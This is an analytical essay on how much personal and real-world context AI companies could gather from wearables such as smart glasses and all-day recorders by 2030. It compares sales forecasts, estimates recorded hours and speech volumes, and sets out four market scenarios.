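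People connect Muse and dots to one service at a time, usually because they want something done, and they can see the result. Recall would have recorded everything by default to help people find things they had seen before, but lifeloggers had seldom looked back at their records. The lack of a visible device probably explains why people other than the owners have not resisted agents much, but usefulness and choice better explain why millions set one up. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Muse is also free and Recall needs a new computer.

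### The argument that OpenAI needs its own device

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and iPhone at Apple, thinks digital records are not enough. *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI has to make hardware because "they cannot get contextual information out of the phone". In his view, Apple withholds this information for privacy reasons, so OpenAI must build its own microphones, cameras and location sensors. He expects a screenless phone that would send what it senses to an AI agent through the user's real phone.

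Other accounts of OpenAI's motives partly agree. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo thinks OpenAI must control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent. IT之家's *iPod之父”：OpenAI曾邀乔纳森·艾维打造实体AI设备，因为苹果永远不会提供数据* (2026) describes a video, supplied by OpenAI's spokesperson, in which chief executive Sam Altman gives another reason. He says AI needs a new kind of device because today's computers were designed for people. He finds it absurd that a computer draws a screen for a person to look at and an AI then reads the screen instead of getting the data directly.

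But context is clearly part of what Altman wants. In November 2025 he said that the planned device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" (Forlini and Herrera, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*).

Fadell's argument is strongest for continuous sensing. Apple lets an app use the microphone, camera and location if the owner agrees, but an app generally cannot keep the camera running while the owner does something else, or read what is in other apps. An assistant on an iPhone therefore cannot watch for when its user puts down the keys.

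His argument is much weaker for digital records, because OpenAI can reach many of them without going through the iPhone. It connects to email and calendars over the internet, with the user's permission. Since August, ChatGPT's desktop app has been able to read and search text messages on newer Macs, so users can share even their conversations in Apple's own messaging app with OpenAI, despite Apple's restrictions.

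Fadell was also guessing at OpenAI's plans, and suggested the device might be a phone, a pendant, a pen or a speaker. He had argued in iClarified's *Tony Fadell Slams AI-First Hype* that a useful assistant needs both a person's history and an awareness of where they are, who they are with and what they are doing. On this view, a device adds to digital records but does not replace them. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that OpenAI's planned speaker would draw on its owner's emails, which fits this view.

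### What digital records leave out

Most talk leaves no digital record. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from sound samples recorded by nearly 400 students that people speak about 16,000 words a day. Software now transcribes some of what people say in meetings, but very little of what they say at dinner. An agent that reads email would find the plumber's invoice but not what the plumber promised in the kitchen, unless somebody wrote it down.

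People tend to write down what they most need to remember, such as appointments and addresses. The lack of ambient devices matters more for things people agree in passing and for relationships, since the people someone lives with may hardly appear in their inbox. An assistant that relied on email could easily have more information about its user's insurance company than about their children.

Location and payment records are better but incomplete. A phone's location history can show that its owner spent an hour in a restaurant, and a card payment can show what the meal cost, but neither shows who else was at the table or where the owner left an umbrella.

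Digital records contain almost nothing about physical skills such as folding a fitted sheet, so robot developers pay people to film their own hands. A company can collect such video quickly without selling devices, as Memories.ai did when it gathered a million hours in a month, but the video provides no personal context.

Glasses could supply far more than a million hours of video. The owners of the seven million pairs sold in 2025 would supply that much in a month if each contributed about nine minutes. To get those videos, Meta would have to start collecting the gallery videos that it now says it leaves on owners' phones.

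## How much real-world context could AI companies hold by 2030?

By 2030, wearable devices could give AI companies anywhere from about 3 million to about 1.5 billion hours of recordings a year. Where the total falls in that range depends much less on sales than on whether people start wearing devices that record all day and how much of the recording leaves the device. Companies might keep written notes of people's days and hardly any recordings, so a count of hours can miss most of what they hold.

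### Are six famous cases enough?

Most of the evidence about what people will tolerate comes from six kinds of device: lifelogging cameras, Google Glass, smart speakers, police body cameras, camera glasses, and pins and pendants. This is a weak basis for a forecast because price, usefulness, daily effort, looks, bystanders' reactions and compulsion could each explain part of what happened, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. The cases also influenced one another. Meta designed its glasses knowing how Glass had failed, so their success is partly a result of that failure.

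The six cases are also famous. Journalists and researchers write more about devices that people fight over or that a large company gives up on than about devices that people install and stop noticing. A list of famous cases therefore probably overstates how often people refuse to live with recording.

Undramatic failures are also easy to overlook. Omdia's figures, reported by MacTech (2026), show that shipments of virtual reality headsets and similar headwear fell every year from their pandemic peak in 2021 until 2025, then by another 38.7% in the first half of 2026. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, which counts differently, found growth of 5.1% in the second quarter, but only because display glasses did well, while shipments of mixed reality headsets fell by 22.3%. People mostly use headsets at home, so bystanders probably had little to do with the decline.

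### Doorbell cameras, dashcams and fitness trackers

Three common devices that seldom come up in arguments about wearables are a useful check on the famous ones.

A doorbell camera, such as Amazon's Ring, is always on and films whatever moves in front of it, including neighbours and delivery drivers who never agreed to be recorded. Millions of homes have one anyway. The owner installs it only once, and the camera is plainly useful because it shows who came to the door and who took the parcel.

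Anger about these cameras came late, after Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 for Search Party, which uses a network of cameras to find a lost dog. Associated Press' *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that the advertisement set off fears of a surveillance society, and that Ring then ended a partnership with Flock Safety, although Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. Flock sells police departments and others roadside cameras that log number plates. According to Fortune (2026), it is active in more than 5,000 American cities, some of which suspended or ended their contracts. Ring told Fortune that the partnership had never gone live and that no videos had passed between the two services. Ring kept Search Party, and BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* explains that owners can turn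 it off for each camera.

People objected to the prospect of somebody searching all the cameras together, even though the advertisement didn't change what any camera recorded. Their reaction fits Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on where information goes. It also suggests that objections can come after millions of devices are in place. Meanwhile, companies can use recordings in ways their customers don't expect. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of training algorithms on videos without consent, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

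Dashcams film the road whenever the engine is running. They became common in Russia, where drivers wanted evidence against insurance fraud. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court found that continuously filming the road broke data protection law, but allowed a driver to use the footage as evidence about an accident. Many dashcams store video on a memory card and record over it when the card is full, so they can film a lot while sending companies very little.

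Fitness trackers measure movement and often heart rate all day. In 2019 Pew Research Center found that about a fifth of American adults regularly wore one or a smartwatch. Trackers sense only the wearer, so bystanders have no reason to object, but owners still lose interest. A 2014 survey by the consultancy Endeavour Partners found that a third of Americans who had owned a wearable device stopped using it within six months.

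These three examples show that people accept continuous capture in some forms. It has spread where a device had one clear purpose, needed little attention and either watched a fixed scene or sensed only its owner. None of the three devices is designed to follow a conversation between friends, as an all-day pendant does. They were also chosen because they are common, so they cannot show how often new devices succeed.

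### A formula for recorded hours

A rough estimate of how much recording a company receives and keeps multiplies the steps of the capture chain:

hours held per year = devices in use × share used daily × hours recorded per day × 365 × share sent × share kept

Suppose ten million people own AI glasses, and on any given day half of them each film for five minutes. They would record about 152 million hours a year, whether or not the footage ever left their phones. If the same five million people recorded for 16 hours a day, the total would be about 29 billion hours. If all ten million owners did so, it would be about 58 billion.

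Filming for 16 hours instead of five minutes multiplies the result by 192. If everybody still filmed for five minutes, the same increase would require 1.9 billion pairs in use.

The last two factors, the share of video sent to the companies and the share they keep, reduce the total. Meta says gallery videos normally stay on the owner's phone, so the share sent is probably small. If a tenth of the 152 million hours reached the companies behind AI glasses and they kept half of that, together they would gain about 7.6 million hours in a year. Memories.ai, a single startup that pays for video, would collect about as much if it reached its target of ten million hours.

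The formula leaves out the pictures that glasses send to an assistant, which matter more than their number suggests because Meta trains on them. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study of how much data exists for training AI, counts one image or one second of video as roughly 30 tokens (a token is a piece of text worth about 0.8 English words). If the five million daily users each sent three pictures a day, they would send 5.5 billion pictures a year, equivalent to about 1.5 million hours of video.

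### What the sales forecasts predict

Forecasts of smart glasses shipments in 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) forecasts shipments of 27.3 million pairs without a display and 12.2 million with one. Omdia predicted 35 million AI glasses, and Smart Analytics Global, quoted by TechDefused, predicted 75 million.

Forecasts for 2026 have been unstable too. In November 2025, IDC forecast 23.7 million smart glasses for 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Chinese smart glasses market will reach a turning point in scale* (2025). In March 2026, Omdia raised its forecast to more than 15 million, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

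| Forecaster and date | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, September 2025 | Over 10 million | 35 million |
| IDC, November 2025 | Over 23.7 million | No figure |
| Omdia, March 2026 | Over 15 million | No figure |
| IDC, June 2026 | 13.6 million without a display, 3 million with one | 27.3 million without a display, 12.2 million with one |
| Smart Analytics Global | No figure | 75 million |

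IDC's two forecasts for 2026 may cover different products, but Omdia's forecasts can be far off even a few months ahead. In September 2025 it expected 5.1 million shipments that year, and it later counted 8.7 million. Its latest forecast for 2026 looks too high. By Omdia's count, companies shipped 4.2 million pairs in the first half, so they would need to ship nearly 11 million in the second half to meet it, compared with about 7 million in the second half of 2025.

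Even estimates of past sales differ. Cyprus Mail, citing Reuters, puts the 2025 total at 9.6 million pairs, of which Meta had 76.1%, or about 7.3 million. Omdia's figure for Meta is almost the same, so the two counts differ mainly over the smaller makers.

The forecasters have their own interests. Research firms sell data to manufacturers and investors, who pay for coverage of markets they expect to grow. Banks' forecasts reach people who are deciding whether to buy shares. When EssilorLuxottica's shares rose 14% in a day, adding nearly $20 billion to the company's value, Reuters' *Ray-Ban maker shares hits all-time high* quoted Barclays' prediction of 60 million smart glasses sold by 2035. It is unclear whether Barclays meant annual or total sales. A year later EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved.

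Sales also depend on prices that manufacturers may not be able to sustain. IDC expects the average price of glasses without a display to fall from $376 in 2026 to $229 in 2030, but it also expects memory chips to stay scarce beyond 2027 because AI data centres need so many. At those prices, unit sales would double but revenue would rise by only about a fifth, giving manufacturers more reason to make money from subscriptions, advertising or data.

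If IDC's forecast is right and a pair of glasses lasts three years, people will have about 70 million pairs without a display in 2030, seven times the number in the worked example.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

Ten million pairs is a reasonable estimate for today. Manufacturers had shipped about 15 million by mid-2026, and if a third of buyers stopped using them, as with early wearables, ten million would still be in use.

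The other assumptions are weaker. No company has published how many owners wear their glasses every day or how long they film, so the nearest measurements come from other products. The assumption that half of owners wear them daily is between the quarter of Muse account holders who use it daily and the 15 of 17 smart speaker owners in Lau's study who did. The assumed five minutes of filming a day is between 20 seconds for a smart speaker household and 20 minutes for a Washington police officer, but it is still a guess, and probably a high one for somebody who mostly uses the glasses for music.

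The table gives a low and a high value for each input. The ranges are rough, but they differ so much that better figures would probably not change their order.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in use | 10 million | 70 million | 7 |
| Share used daily | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Recording per day | 1 minute | 16 hours | 960 |
| Share sent | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| Share kept | 10% | 100% | 10 |

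Recording time affects the totals most, followed by the share of video sent. But the two are connected because streaming video all day would drain the battery, so the highest totals are unlikely. If the five million people filming for 16 hours a day sent only 1% of their video, companies would receive about 290 million hours. That is about twice what triggered capture would produce if every owner sent everything, a much smaller gap than the 192-to-one difference in recording time.

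Storage costs also limit how much raw video companies could keep. Eight hours of high-definition video, compressed to five megabits a second, takes up 18 gigabytes. If ten million people recorded that much daily and a company kept it all, it would have about 66 billion gigabytes after a year. At one cent per gigabyte per month, storage would then cost about $660 million a month, and the bill would keep growing.

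### Speech compared with public text

All-day recording is already practical for speech, since Amazon's Bee wristband runs for about a week on a charge. If a million people each wore a recorder that picked up 30,000 words a day, they would produce about 11 trillion words a year, or nearly 14 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's public text contains about 300 trillion tokens usable for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A year of those million people's conversations would equal less than 5% of the central estimate.

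Measurements suggest that 30,000 words is too high. In 2007, Matthias Mehl estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day. In a newer interview, *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), he gives an average of 12,700, based on 22 studies of about 2,200 people. The daily average fell by 338 words each year between 2005 and 2019, perhaps because people text more and talk less to cashiers and neighbours. If the fall continued, people would speak about 9,000 words a day in 2030, but Mehl has no data after 2019, and the participants all came from Western countries.

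A recorder also picks up other people's speech. For *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 people wore a smartwatch that transcribed speech all day for a week or more. The wearers produced 57% of the utterances. If other people's utterances were about as long, someone who speaks 12,700 words takes part in conversations totalling about 22,000 words.

The watches captured far less than that: 15,066 utterances averaging 49 words, or between 5,000 and 9,000 words per person per day. A study using phones got a similar result. In *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, software recorded 15-second clips at all hours from 86 people and found intelligible speech in 16% of the clips. The average participant's clips contained 4,379 words in about 15 hours of sound, or roughly 7,000 words over a full day.

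Microphones in pockets and on wrists probably miss a lot of speech, so companies would not receive all of it. At 7,000 words a day each, a million people would supply about 2.6 trillion words a year, or about 1% of usable public text. Matching all of that text in one year would take about 94 million people.

Even this comparison favours the recorders. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for discarding poor text and training on the rest several times, whereas the speech figure includes every remark, however trivial. The speech figure also counts a conversation twice if both people wear recorders.

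Speech is also a small source of data compared with written messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the messages sent through Meta's apps in 2020 amounted to about 165 trillion tokens a year, about 50 times what a million recorders would supply. That is probably an underestimate, because they count an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, while their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about seven. They doubt that companies will train on private messages at scale, because doing so would violate users' privacy and risk lawsuits, and because competing companies hold the data. WhatsApp also encrypts its messages so that Meta cannot read them. Lawsuits are at least as likely over recorded conversations, since some of the people recorded never agreed to any terms of service.

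All-day recorders would add rather little to the training of general language models, but they would be much more useful to an assistant. At 7,000 words a day, a company would have about 2.6 million words a year about one person's life, as much text as 25 long books. Storing it costs almost nothing, since a year of transcripts from a million people would fit on one large hard drive. Police departments delete video because it is expensive to store, but a company would not have that reason to delete text.

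### Four paths to 2030

The table describes four paths the market could take. Estimates of hours held, where given, are based on the assumption that companies receive a tenth of what devices record and keep half of that. The odds are judgements. The paths could overlap, since a few million people might wear all-day recorders while most owners of glasses only take photos.

| Path | Devices and use | Recorded per year | Companies hold | Rough odds |
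|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses stall | 10 million, a fifth used daily for 5 minutes | 61 million hours | 3 million hours | 20% |
| Triggered capture spreads | 70 million, half used daily for 5 minutes | 1.1 billion hours | 53 million hours | 50% |
| All-day capture becomes notes | 20 million, half used daily for 8 hours | 29 billion hours | Few recordings, but up to 26 trillion words | 25% |
| All-day recordings go to companies | 20 million, half used daily for 8 hours | 29 billion hours | 1.5 billion hours | 5% |

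Sales of smart glasses could stall if bans spread, prices stay high or Meta decides to stop funding its losses. Its hardware division lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which took its total losses toward $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). Headset sales fell for years despite Meta's spending. The clearest sign of a stall would be a fall in shipments during 2027, when Google's and Samsung's glasses will be on sale as well as Meta's. AI companies would still get personal context from email, calendars and chats, so they would mostly lose a view of the physical world.

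The spread of triggered capture is the most likely path because it needs no new technology and little change in behaviour. Sales also have room to grow, since Meta officially sells its glasses in only 17 countries, according to Cyprus Mail, and rival glasses are reaching the shops. But companies could hold far more data without any extra sales. If a manufacturer uploaded every gallery video by default and kept them all, the 53 million hours would become about 1.1 billion, a twentyfold rise, and even half of that would be a tenfold rise. Emails announcing new terms, like the one Meta sent owners in April 2025, would therefore be a better sign of how much data companies will hold than quarterly sales.

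Bee already turns all-day recordings into notes, and Meta reportedly plans something similar for its super-sensing glasses. The difficulty is getting ten million people to wear such a device on an ordinary day, which is four times the number of users Plaud reports for its meeting recorders. Assistants would have to make the recordings useful enough for people to bother charging the device and explaining it to friends. Consent laws would still apply even if the audio were deleted afterwards.

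How much data companies held would depend on where the notes were stored. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), a paper that tests how well AI systems remember recorded days, proposes processing audio entirely on the device and keeping the transcripts there in encrypted storage, so the company would hold neither. It also warns that long records covering health, money and relationships make it much easier to profile someone. Signs of this path would include Meta selling the super-sensing glasses, particularly with the recording light off, or a manufacturer publishing the share of customers who still wear an all-day recorder after a year. Neither has happened.

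Companies are least likely to collect all-day recordings in bulk, because a pair of glasses cannot yet film for eight hours and transcripts meet most of an assistant's needs. Robot training is the most plausible other reason to want the video. Cost would not stop companies if they were selective. Keeping a twentieth of the video would cost about $33 million a month after a year, which is small beside the losses Meta already accepts. Signs of bulk collection would be manufacturers offering owners discounts or payments for footage, manufacturers extending how long they store it, and European regulators accepting legitimate interest as grounds for training on footage of bystanders. A public reaction like the one to Search Party could still stop the collection, but the cameras might already be in use by then.
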